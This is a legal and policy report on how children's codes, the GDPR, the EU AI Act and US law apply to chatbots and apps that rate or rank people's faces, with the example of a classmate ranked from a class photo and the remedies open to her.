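The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* wrote part of this approach into the UK's main data protection law, which already required companies to build data protection into their designs. Services that children are likely to use must now take account of "children's higher protection matters". According to *Navigating the Data Use and Access Act (DUAA) 2025*, a summary by the accountancy firm BDO, these include how best to protect and support children when they use services. Companies must also consider that children may know less about the risks of data processing and have different needs at different ages. In *New UK data law*, the campaign group 5Rights credits the amendment to its honorary president, Beeban Kidron. All the Act's data protection provisions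 were in force by June 2026, according to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025).

Companies now have a duty to take children's needs into account, not just guidance to do so. But a company could meet that duty and still decide to offer face ratings.

### A face-rating app under the code

A British company planning an app that rates selfies out of ten must first decide whether children are likely to use it. It could hardly conclude that they aren't, whatever age limit it puts in its terms, because teenage boys are prominent among the followers of looksmaxxing.

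The company must then establish users' ages or treat everyone as a child. Asking users to tick a box is unlikely to be enough for a product that obviously risks harming their self-esteem. Rating apps with no meaningful age check, like the ones that Austria, the nurse, tried, would have to treat every user as a child.

In its impact assessment, the company must consider how a score of 3 out of 10 might affect a 14-year-old, and what classmates might do with a shareable score card. It could then remove the cards or replace the score with advice on lighting. However, the company doesn't have to publish the assessment, so parents and researchers may never learn which risks it considered.

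The rule against detrimental use depends heavily on whether harm has been shown. Lee and colleagues showed that a low place in a visible ranking upsets adolescents, at least briefly, which counts against a leaderboard of users' faces. Nobody has shown that a private score for looks has the same effect. The company could therefore argue that its scores comply, although evidence is lacking partly because few researchers have looked for it.

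Scoring a person's looks evaluates an aspect of that person, so it probably counts as profiling. Keeping scoring off by default would change little, because a user who uploads a selfie and presses "rate me" has turned it on. The requirement to protect children from profiling's harmful effects matters more. A company that knows some users are anxious about their faces would need to explain how its safeguards help them, and a disclaimer that scores are only for fun would be a weak answer.

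The rule on nudges would stop the app from pressing a child to add photos it does not need. Under the standards as a whole, the company can realistically either keep children out with an effective age check or give them something other than a score. The best interests of the child need not override every commercial interest, but it is hard to see how an unfavourable score serves a 15-year-old.

### A chatbot used by a 15-year-old

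The code also applies to a general chatbot that a 15-year-old is likely to use, but face ratings are only one of its thousands of uses, so the developer could write a long impact assessment that never mentions them. The developer would have little excuse for leaving them out now that clinicians have described teenagers asking chatbots to rate them harshly.

Profiling defaults matter more for a chatbot than for a rating app. If a boy asks a chatbot with a memory feature about his jaw, it might bring up his jaw days later when he asks what to wear to a party. He never asked for a lasting record of his insecurity. Under the code, developers should turn off any memory feature that builds such a profile of a child, unless they have a compelling reason to turn it on.

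A chatbot may also end its replies by offering to do more, such as "Upload another photo and I'll compare them." This encourages a child to provide data that the original question did not require, so the standard on nudges could cover it. An offer to talk about why the child is worried would not require another photo.

The code regulates how companies use children's data but does not list answers an AI system must not give. A developer could comply by having its system refuse to rate a 15-year-old's face, describe the photo, or perhaps give a carefully worded opinion. Companies' own rules for teenagers are often more specific about appearance.

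### How other codes compare

In February 2026, South Carolina became the fifth American state to pass a design code, after California, Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont, according to Wilson Sonsini's *South Carolina Becomes Fifth State*. The European Commission instead issued guidelines, in July 2025, on Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security.

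The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published its *Children's privacy code* (2026) in October as guidance for organisations. It includes sections on avoiding profiling and on practices that "introduce or amplify privacy harms". It also calls for opt-in consent, according to Kervin's *Canada launches Children's Privacy Code for stronger protections* (2026).

| Rules | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on appearance scoring |
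|---|---|---|---|
| UK Children's Code | Best interests, impact assessment, limits on profiling and harmful data use | In force | Makes scoring child users hard to justify |
| California | Age estimation, private default settings, impact assessment, limits on data use | Assessments and most limits on data use blocked; block on age estimation lifted | The most relevant duties are blocked |
| Maryland | Impact assessment and use of data in children's best interests | Took effect in 2024; under challenge | Companies must consider severe emotional harm that they could foresee |
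| Nebraska | Protective defaults and limits on data and design features | Took effect in January 2026 | Limits data and features more than scores themselves |
| South Carolina | Reasonable care to prevent harms, and public audits | Took effect in February 2026; under challenge | Could cover scores that cause severe distress |
| Vermont | Duty of care over design and data use, and age assurance | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027; under challenge | Could cover distress to young users |
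| EU guidelines | Protective defaults and risk reviews for platforms open to minors | Law in force; guidelines advisory | Filters linked to poor body image off by default |
| Australia | Collection and use of a child's information must suit the child's best interests | Draft published; final code due by 10 December | Could restrict scoring of users and other children |
| Canada | Impact assessment, opt-in consent, profiling off by default | Published as guidance | Discourages scoring child users |

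The European guidelines deal with appearance more directly than most of the codes. Besides the rule on filters, they advise platforms not to switch on AI chatbots automatically for minors or entice minors to use them. But Article 28 covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, so a stand-alone chatbot usually falls outside it. The article also exempts small firms, which could include a rating app run by two people.

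South Carolina's law is unusual because outsiders can see some of what companies do. Companies had to publish an audit by 1 July 2026 covering matters such as their design features, algorithms and age-estimation methods, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *South Carolina's Age-Appropriate Code Design Act*. The law's duty of care covers "severe emotional distress", according to Morrison Foerster's *The Youth Panic Playbook* (2026). If a pupil felt miserable for an evening after a low score, that would probably not be severe enough.

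Vermont's duty of care also covers emotional distress that a company could reasonably foresee. However, under the law, the content a young person views cannot by itself establish that distress. A company could argue that a score is content, and that the duty covers only how the app collects photos or keeps users coming back.

### The First Amendment challenges

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta, Snap, TikTok and X, has challenged the codes in California, Maryland, South Carolina and Vermont. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) identifies two arguments behind most challenges to such laws. The first is that a duty to prevent harm restricts speech because of its content, which the First Amendment rarely allows. Such a law must survive strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. The second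 is that terms such as "materially detrimental" and "well-being" are too vague for businesses to know what they must do.

California's legislature passed its code unanimously in 2022, but a federal district court blocked it before it took effect. On appeal in 2024, the Ninth Circuit kept the block on the impact assessments because California had tied them to reducing children's exposure to harmful material. Civil liberties groups welcomed that ruling. In *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, the ACLU of Northern California objected to making companies censor "harmful content", but noted that privacy rules unrelated to content are often constitutional.

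The district court then blocked the whole law again, reasoning that its coverage depends on what a website contains. The Ninth Circuit largely reversed this in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* on 12 March 2026. NetChoice had challenged the law on its face, so it had to set out the law's full range of applications and show that too many were unconstitutional. The judges held that it had not done so for the law as a whole or for the requirement to estimate users' ages. They kept the block on four limits on data use and on a ban on "dark patterns" (manipulative designs) because these provisions did not make clear what they prohibited.

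Both sides could claim some success. NetChoice says five of the six substantive provisions it challenged remain blocked. The privacy group EPIC emphasises in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that other parts can take effect and that California could rewrite the vague provisions. Holland & Knight cautions that the law could stay unenforced for some time, because California agreed to a temporary pause during an earlier round of the case. For face ratings, the blocked provisions matter most. They include the rules against profiling children by default and using a child's information in materially detrimental ways.

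A law written to avoid one of the two constitutional objections may invite the other. A rule against data uses that are "materially detrimental" to children does not single out any message, but businesses may not know what it covers. A rule against ranking children by looks is clear, but a chatbot developer could argue that it bans speech because of its content. Lawmakers might do better with a precise rule about data, such as a ban on processing a child's photo to produce an attractiveness score. The district court thought NetChoice was unlikely to win its First Amendment challenge to California's limits on data use, and faulted the limits only for vagueness. But courts could see a ban on producing a score as a ban on expressing an opinion.

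EPIC argues that the newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid the terms that the Ninth Circuit found vague, but NetChoice still sued South Carolina four days after the state's law took effect. In March 2026 it asked the court to suspend the law, arguing that it is unconstitutionally vague and restricts speech (NetChoice, 2026). Maryland's law was still in effect in early 2026 while the parties prepared to exchange evidence, according to JD Supra's *South Carolina's New Age-Appropriate Code Design Act Signed into Law*.

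The Vermont case, filed in November 2026, raises a problem for companies that want to treat teenagers differently. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports that NetChoice reads the law as barring websites from using information about a minor to tailor their services. On that reading, a chatbot might be unable to apply stricter rules about appearance in response to signs that a user is 15. This is the plaintiff's interpretation, and Vermont may well answer that the law, which was written to protect minors, does not forbid such safeguards.

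Other appeals courts have recently sided with states over a different kind of law. In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit allowed Georgia to enforce age checks on social media (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*) and Florida to restrict children's access (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*). The Sixth Circuit had ruled for Ohio in June. On the website Techdirt, Masnick accused that court of relying on alarming stories and ignoring more complicated evidence. These rulings concern who may use social media, so they don't settle whether a state can regulate how a service treats the children who use it, but they suggest that NetChoice may not win everywhere.

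### Ofcom's rules on bodies and bullying

The UK also has codes on protecting children from harmful online content, which the communications regulator Ofcom publishes under the Online Safety Act 2023. The codes took effect in July 2025. Ofcom's categories of harmful content include "body stigma content", which shames or otherwise stigmatises body types or physical features. A post that mocks the pupil who came last in a ranking could fall into this category. It could also be bullying content, which under the Act includes content that targets a person and is humiliating or degrading.

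Whether a chatbot has to follow these rules depends on how it works. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots on services where users can share content with one another, and chatbots that search several websites or databases. It does not cover a chatbot that does neither, unless the chatbot produces pornography. The government announced in February 2026 that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, but those duties would not usually apply to a cruel ranking of faces, because such a ranking is usually legal.

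Ofcom's rules can therefore cover the class ranking once a pupil posts it on social media, but not when a chatbot first writes it. The platform then has a duty under the Act, although the company that produced the ranking may have none.

### The privacy cost of checking ages

A company can't give children special treatment without some idea of which users are children. Age assurance ranges from asking for a birth date to inspecting a passport or analysing a face. More reliable methods usually require more personal data, from adults as well as children. In *Privacy Commissioner statement on under-16s social media ban* (2026), New Zealand's privacy commissioner, Michael Webster, warned of data breaches, wrong estimates and the reuse of information that companies collected for other reasons.

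Identity verification carries a risk of data breaches. Sugue reports that members of the US Congress from both parties questioned identity-verification companies after a breach reportedly exposed large numbers of identity documents.

Even a fairly accurate age check inconveniences many adults. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18, and its check is wrong for 5% of children and 5% of adults. It would treat 5,000 children as adults and 45,000 adults as children. Those adults would have to accept the restrictions meant for children or provide stronger proof of age.

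Face-rating apps already have the user's photo, so they could estimate age from it without asking for anything new. This would be convenient, but Webster worries about this kind of reuse. An app that estimated a user's age and then deleted the photo and the estimate would pose much less risk than one that kept them for advertising.

Companies can avoid much of the problem by giving all users the protections meant for children, because both the UK code and the draft Australian code then let them skip age checks. Biometric Update's *Australia's data watchdog calls for input on draft Children's Online Privacy Code* predicts that many platforms will buy age-checking technology anyway, partly because Australia separately requires them to keep under-16s off social media. The Alannah & Madeline Foundation, an Australian children's charity, proposes in *Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026) that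 every user get strong protection by default, with an age check only for those who want to lower it.

This approach suits chatbots well. A developer could set a chatbot not to score anyone's looks by default, and ask for proof of age only from adults who want their own selfies rated. Most users would never need to prove their age. Adults who want a rating but don't want to identify themselves would have to go without one, which is a fairly small loss.

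### Do any of these rules protect the classmate?

Age checks and private default settings apply to the account holder, so they don't protect the pupils in a class photo that a pupil's adult brother uploads to a chatbot. Many of the pupils probably have their own chatbot accounts with every protection switched on, but those settings don't affect his conversation.

The UK Children's Code has the same weakness, because its impact assessments concern children who are likely to use the service. The 2025 Act does not clearly close the gap, since it partly concerns how to protect children "when using" a service. Its reminder that children may know less about the risks of data processing is broader, and arguably applies even more to a pupil in somebody else's photo than to a user.

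General data protection law fills some of this gap. It requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk to "natural persons", which includes people who are not users. A developer assessing a photo feature should therefore consider everyone whose face customers might upload. But the developer must first recognise that the risk is high, and a company that thinks only about its customers could easily miss it.

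California's law goes further on paper. It prohibits businesses from using the personal information of "any child" in ways they have reason to know are materially detrimental to a child's wellbeing, and its definition of a child covers any California resident under 18, not only users. Penalties run to $2,500 per child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones, so a developer could owe up to $75,000 or $225,000 for a class of 30. However, the prohibition is one of the provisions the Ninth Circuit left blocked as too vague.

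Australia's draft code offers the most promising protection before a ranking is made. The OAIC's *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026), from the country's information commissioner, would let a company collect personal information about a child only if doing so was consistent with the child's best interests. The draft repeatedly refers to information "about a child" and uses the separate term "end-user" for the duty to establish age. Read literally, it would therefore protect the classmate.

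The OAIC's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026) supports this reading. Its factors for judging a child's best interests include the likely mental impact and the effect on social development. It also notes that companies must collect information from the person it concerns unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. A chatbot developer could argue that contacting 30 pupils is impracticable, but it would still have to show that collecting their photo was consistent with their best interests. It could probably show this if the user wanted to brighten the picture, but not if the user wanted to rank the faces in it.

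The draft's consent rule may help less than it appears to. Companies could use or disclose information about a child only with consent, which a parent would have to give if the child was under 15. But this rule builds on a part of Australian privacy law about using information for a purpose other than the one the company collected it for. If a pupil uploads a photo specifically for ranking, the developer could argue that ranking was the original purpose and that the consent rule does not apply. The best-interests test for collecting the photo would still apply.

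The developer might also not know that the people in a photo are under 18, because the draft requires it to establish only users' ages. The developer could claim that it cannot identify unnamed pupils, even though everyone in the group chat can. It is also unclear whether the code would treat an AI-generated ranking as the pupils' personal information. The Alannah & Madeline Foundation wants the definition to cover inferred and generated information as far as the law allows, and wants stronger protection against harm from other people as well as from companies.

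The draft would also let a child ask a company to destroy information about them, even if the child is not a user. A pupil who learned which chatbot had ranked the class could use this right. But the company could normally take up to 30 days to respond, which children and parents told the foundation was too long. A ranking can spread through a school in an afternoon, and destroying the company's copy would not remove screenshots from people's phones.

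The final Australian code may differ from the draft. The OAIC's *Children's Online Privacy Code* page lists 135 written submissions on the draft and a 10 December 2026 deadline for registering the final version. Australia's Parliament also passed a wider law on 25 November that creates a "digital duty of care", according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026).

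Once someone has posted a ranking, the UK's Online Safety Act offers the classmate more direct help. Platforms must let "affected persons" report harmful content, including people who are the subject of a post but do not use the service. The Act's definition of harm also covers what people do to someone else because of content they have seen. This kind of harm includes classmates teasing a pupil after reading a ranking, even if she never sees it herself. But she or an adult has to find out about the ranking before they can report it, and removing the post does not undo the teasing that has already happened.

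The voluntary Children & AI Design Code, which 5Rights published in 2025, covers a wider group of children. It is meant for anyone who builds or deploys AI systems that affect children, including systems not made for them, and it sets out how to look for risks throughout a system's life. A developer that followed the code would have good reason to test what its chatbot does with a class photo, whoever uploads it. That test would cost very little, but the code has no penalty for skipping it.

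## What the law gives the person who is scored

Children's codes mostly protect users, so a girl whom a chatbot ranked thirtieth in her class has to rely on more general law. She might have a claim against the classmate who asked for the ranking or the company whose chatbot produced it. In the European Union, her best claims come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people whether or not they use the service that handles their data. The UK kept a similar law after leaving the EU. The United States has no general equivalent, so an American pupil would have to bring her complaint under laws on defamation, deceptive business practices, biometric data or schools.

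### The classmate who asked

A ranking of looks is personal data even though it is an opinion. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's script were information about the trainee. By the same reasoning, "thirtieth out of 30" is information about the girl if someone can identify her.

However, the GDPR does not apply to individuals who handle data for purely personal or household purposes. A boy who asks for the ranking, reads it and tells nobody is almost certainly exempt, so the girl has no data protection claim against him.

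Sharing the ranking can end the exemption. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer at a Swedish church, put up web pages about her colleagues. The Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that the exemption did not cover these pages, because an indefinite number of people could read them. A ranking in a public TikTok post would also fall outside the exemption. A group chat is harder to classify, because the Court has not set a number of readers at which private sharing becomes publication. A chat among five close friends looks private, while one that the whole year group can join looks more like publication. A Dutch court took a strict view in 2020. It applied the GDPR to pictures a grandmother had posted of her grandchild on Facebook, partly because it could not rule out that strangers would see them.

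Once the exemption ends, the boy becomes a "controller", the legal term for whoever decides why and how to use the data. He then needs a legal ground for sharing the ranking, and he probably doesn't have one. The girl can demand that he delete the ranking, though she would probably get faster results by going to a parent or head teacher than to a data protection authority.

### The company behind the chatbot

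The boy's exemption does not protect the company. Under the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for personal or household processing. That is normally the developer of a consumer chatbot, or the owner of a face-rating app built on another company's model.

Ranking faces probably also counts as profiling under the GDPR. The regulation's examples of profiling include evaluating work performance, health, reliability and behaviour. Looks are not among them, but the list is only illustrative.

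Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to profile someone. Consent is one, but the girl did not give it. A contract is another, but it must be with the person whose data the company uses, so her classmate's subscription doesn't count. That leaves "legitimate interests", which a company can rely on only if the processing is necessary for a legitimate purpose and the girl's interests do not outweigh that purpose. The GDPR requires particular care when the person being profiled is a child. Ranking a class for fun would probably fail this test, though courts have not yet settled the question.

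The GDPR's stricter rules on biometric data give limited protection to people who are scored. The rules cover data used to identify someone uniquely, and a model can rate a face without identifying the person.

On paper, the girl has several other rights. A company that obtains her data from someone else must tell her, and must give her a copy if she asks. She can object to profiling that a company justifies by its legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. She can also demand that the company erase data it has no ground to keep. It normally has a month to respond.

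These rights work badly for someone who appears in a user's photo. The company doesn't know who she is, and the GDPR excuses it from notifying people when that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If she asks for her data, the company has to find one conversation among millions. She could send a copy of the photo, but the company may be unable to match it to a conversation.

If she objected to being ranked, the company would have to recognise her face in every new upload to make sure that nobody ranked her again, which would be more intrusive than the ranking. It could avoid this by refusing to rank any child's looks.

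She could also seek compensation. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a claimant must prove actual damage, but that it need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Distress might therefore qualify if she could show that the company's unlawful processing caused it.

### When a score counts as a decision

The leading case on scoring is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A lender turned down a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

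Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a credit score. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, and a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Producing the score was itself a decision because the lender drew "strongly" on it.

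The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank alone had counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score under these rules, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Such decisions are now lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The ruling does not bind British courts, and the UK's 2025 Act has loosened the country's rules on automated decisions.

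The class ranking has a similar gap. The boy cannot explain why the girl came last, and the company can say that it only answered his question. But a beauty score would rarely meet the third condition, because nobody uses it to decide anything comparable to a loan. Being shut out by her classmates may affect the girl just as much, but the GDPR's examples are automatic credit refusals and recruitment without human involvement, and classmates who tease her are making their own choices.

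A beauty score could meet the condition if an organisation acted on it. If a modelling agency automatically rejected every applicant whom a rating service scored below 7, the service would be making a decision about each applicant, even though the agency sent the rejections. If the applicants were 15, the GDPR's preamble would also be relevant, because under it such decisions should not concern children. A more common example is a recruiter who follows a model's ranking of CVs without reviewing it.

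### The ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of social scoring since 2 February 2025, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) explains. The ban covers scores in the form of a number, a ranking or a label. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, every element of the ban must be present at once, so a score alone would not bring the class photo under it.

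| Element | Does one class ranking meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes, the developer does; the Act puts no duties on a pupil who uses it privately |
| The system evaluates or classifies people | Yes |
| It does so over a certain period of time | Normally not |
| It relies on social behaviour, or on personal or personality characteristics | Probably, if looks are a personal characteristic |
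| The score leads, or could lead, to unfavourable treatment | Possibly, if classmates exclude someone |
| The treatment occurs in an unrelated setting, or is unjustified or disproportionate | Arguably, since looks do not justify excluding anyone |

The third element is the clearest obstacle. The Commission takes it to mean that a one-time rating based on data from one specific context should not be enough, but adds that authorities should consider all the circumstances so that companies cannot evade the ban. In its example, cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp collect data over time, and a system uses the data to assess which migrants might abscond. A chatbot that ranks the faces in one photo has no such data collected over time.

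A letting service that scored applicants on years of social media posts and turned away those with low scores would come much closer, because it would use information from people's social lives to deny them housing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes social scoring as a "contextual" prohibition, and the rule about unrelated settings resembles Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity.

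Two other bans in the same article might apply to some scoring. One covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The Commission lists body dissatisfaction and eating disorders among the harms that addictive designs can do to young users, and it also counts harm to people other than the user. A face-rating app that kept drawing insecure teenagers back for new scores might fall under this ban, but a chatbot that answers one request about a photo probably would not.

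The other ban, in OpenAI's summary, covers categorising people from biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk if its system answers "Which of my classmates looks gay?" than if it answers "Who is the best-looking?"

Even if a ban applied, it would not give the girl compensation. She could complain to a national authority, which could fine the company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

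### When pupils graded their teachers

European courts faced a version of this problem when pupils began to grade their teachers online. On the German site Spickmich, pupils graded them from 1 (best) to 6 on qualities such as "cool and funny", "human" and "fair marks". SCL's *Displease Sir* (2009) reports that the site had about 1.1 million users and listed 448,000 teachers. The site displayed an average only after ten pupils had rated a teacher, and it discarded ratings made up entirely of top marks or fails. A teacher with an average of 4.3 sued to have her data deleted.

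Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against her in June 2009. It accepted that the marks were personal data and denied the site the exemption for journalism. But it held that the site could use the data without her consent unless her interests outweighed the pupils' freedom of expression. It found that they did not, mainly because the marks concerned her work and not her private life. She had also not shown any specific harm, and the court called the opinions "neither abusive nor insulting", as quoted in International Business Times' *German court rules pupils can rate teachers online*.

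To reach this result, the court had to adapt a rule written for credit agencies. Moos (2009) explains in *Privacy aspects of Internet rating Web sites* that the rule required anyone receiving the data to show a justified interest in it, which anonymous pupils could not do. The court waived this requirement to protect free speech. It also gave weight to the fact that only registered users could see the ratings, although SCL points out that the site did not check their details.

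The French site note2be fared worse in court. *Bad Grade for Grading Site* (Gelly, 2008) reports that it published teachers' names, schools, subjects and average grades, along with a "Top 10". Within five weeks of its launch, a Paris court ordered it to remove the names. EDRi's *French website Note2Be.com closed by court order* (2008) reports that the site faced a €1,000 penalty for each breach. According to SCL, the court's reason was the danger to the functioning of the education system.

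Three days later, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, also found against note2be. It objected that users could mistake the site's grades for official ones, that the grading was too subjective, and that nobody could verify its quality. Above all, Gelly writes, the owner had not obtained the teachers' consent. The CNIL also thought that a commercial site dependent on its audience had no legitimate standing to grade individual teachers.

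The German court treated the lack of consent as a reason to weigh the interests on each side, while the CNIL treated it as the main defect. But the sites also differed, since Spickmich showed ratings only to users registered for the teacher's school. Both rulings predate the GDPR. Austria's courts have since taken the German approach under the GDPR, as David Bierbauer explains in an interview with the University of Graz's law faculty (REWI). The courts allowed Lernsieg, an app on which pupils rate teachers for qualities such as patience and fairness. Lernsieg requires a phone number to prevent repeat ratings and does not accept written comments.

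Almost everything that helped Spickmich would count against a ranking of pupils by looks. The ranking would judge their appearance rather than their work, most of them are children, and their classmates have no comparable interest in the result. The CNIL's fear that users would mistake the grades for official ones resembles Branley-Bell's concern that people take an AI's number for a finding. The German and Austrian rulings offer much more support to a pupil who asks a chatbot to grade a teacher's lessons, although Spickmich required at least ten ratings and a chatbot may rely on one pupil's account.

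### Opinions, deception and face scans in the United States

American law generally protects ratings as opinions. The website Avvo scored lawyers from 1 to 10, and John Henry Browne, a Seattle criminal defence lawyer, sued over his score. In *Browne v. Avvo* (2007), a federal court dismissed the case because the First Amendment protected the rating. Avvo chose which facts mattered and how much weight to give them, so nobody could prove the number true or false.

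A girl who sued for defamation over a ranking of looks would probably lose for the same reason. The protection does not cover false statements of fact, so she would have a better case if the chatbot had invented an arrest to explain a low score for character. Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it did, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI.

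In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled that a site that rated people without their consent had broken consumer protection law, but for deceiving consumers rather than for rating people. The site, Jerk.com, displayed profiles of more than 73 million people, including children, and labelled people "Jerk" or "not a Jerk". It claimed that users had written the profiles, when it had taken most of the material from Facebook, and it sold $30 memberships with false promises that buyers could dispute information in the profiles. An appeals court upheld the finding of deception in 2016.

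An honest version of Jerk.com might therefore have avoided this case. The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A classmate in somebody else's photo cannot avoid being ranked, but the FTC would still have to show substantial injury, and the company would invoke the First Amendment.

Illinois offers a more promising claim. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written permission before it scans someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. The state's supreme court confirmed in 2019, in a case about a 14-year-old's thumbprint at a theme park, that they need not prove harm beyond the violation itself. If the law applied to a class of 30, a negligent company could owe $30,000.

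The law may not apply, because it excludes ordinary photographs. The pupils would have to show that the model had scanned the geometry of their faces, which is easier to show for an app that measures jaws and symmetry than for a general chatbot. Clayton Zellmer, who had never used Facebook, sued after it analysed his face in photos that friends had uploaded. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that the law can protect non-users too, but ruled against him because the numbers Facebook had derived from his face could not identify him. A company that rates faces without being able to recognise them could use the same defence.

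Under a 1999 Supreme Court ruling, a school that receives federal money can be liable if it knows that pupils are sexually harassing another pupil and responds with deliberate indifference. The harassment must be severe and pervasive enough to deny the victim equal access to education. One ranking would seldom meet that standard, but months of sexual taunts based on it could. Most schools can act much sooner under their own bullying rules.

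In 2019, girls at Bethesda-Chevy Chase High School in Maryland pressed their school to act after boys had ranked 18 of them by looks, with scores to a decimal place. The school first gave one boy a day's detention. After dozens of girls complained as a group, it brought the girls and boys together to discuss the harm, without anyone having to establish who controlled the data or whether the scores were opinions.

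### What a scored teenager could do

The easiest remedies to use require the least knowledge of how the ranking came about.

| Remedy | What the pupil must find out | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Complain to the school | That the ranking exists, and ideally who shared it | The school may treat it as a joke |
| Report the post to the platform | Where it appeared | Copies remain on people's phones |
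| Demand that the asker delete it (EU or UK) | Who asked, and how widely they shared it | The exemption for personal use |
| Ask the company for access or erasure (EU or UK) | Which chatbot produced it | The company may be unable to find the conversation |
| Sue under Illinois's biometric law | Which company analysed the photo, and how | Proving a scan of face geometry |

A pupil should therefore take a screenshot of the ranking before anyone deletes it, showing the date, the chat and who posted it. The person who asked for the ranking can supply most of the missing details, including the chatbot's name and the time of the request, and a teacher can get these more easily than a classmate can.

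Pupils would also need help with the paperwork. When note2be appeared, a French teachers' union gave its members model letters for demanding access, deletion or a right of reply, according to EDRi's *Note2be.com under investigation by CNIL* (2008). A school or children's charity could give similar letters to pupils whom a chatbot has scored.

A pupil who never hears about the ranking cannot use any of these remedies. But data protection authorities can investigate a company without a complaint from the person affected. Austria's authority opened its inquiry into Lernsieg on its own initiative after press reports, although it closed the case in the app's favour.
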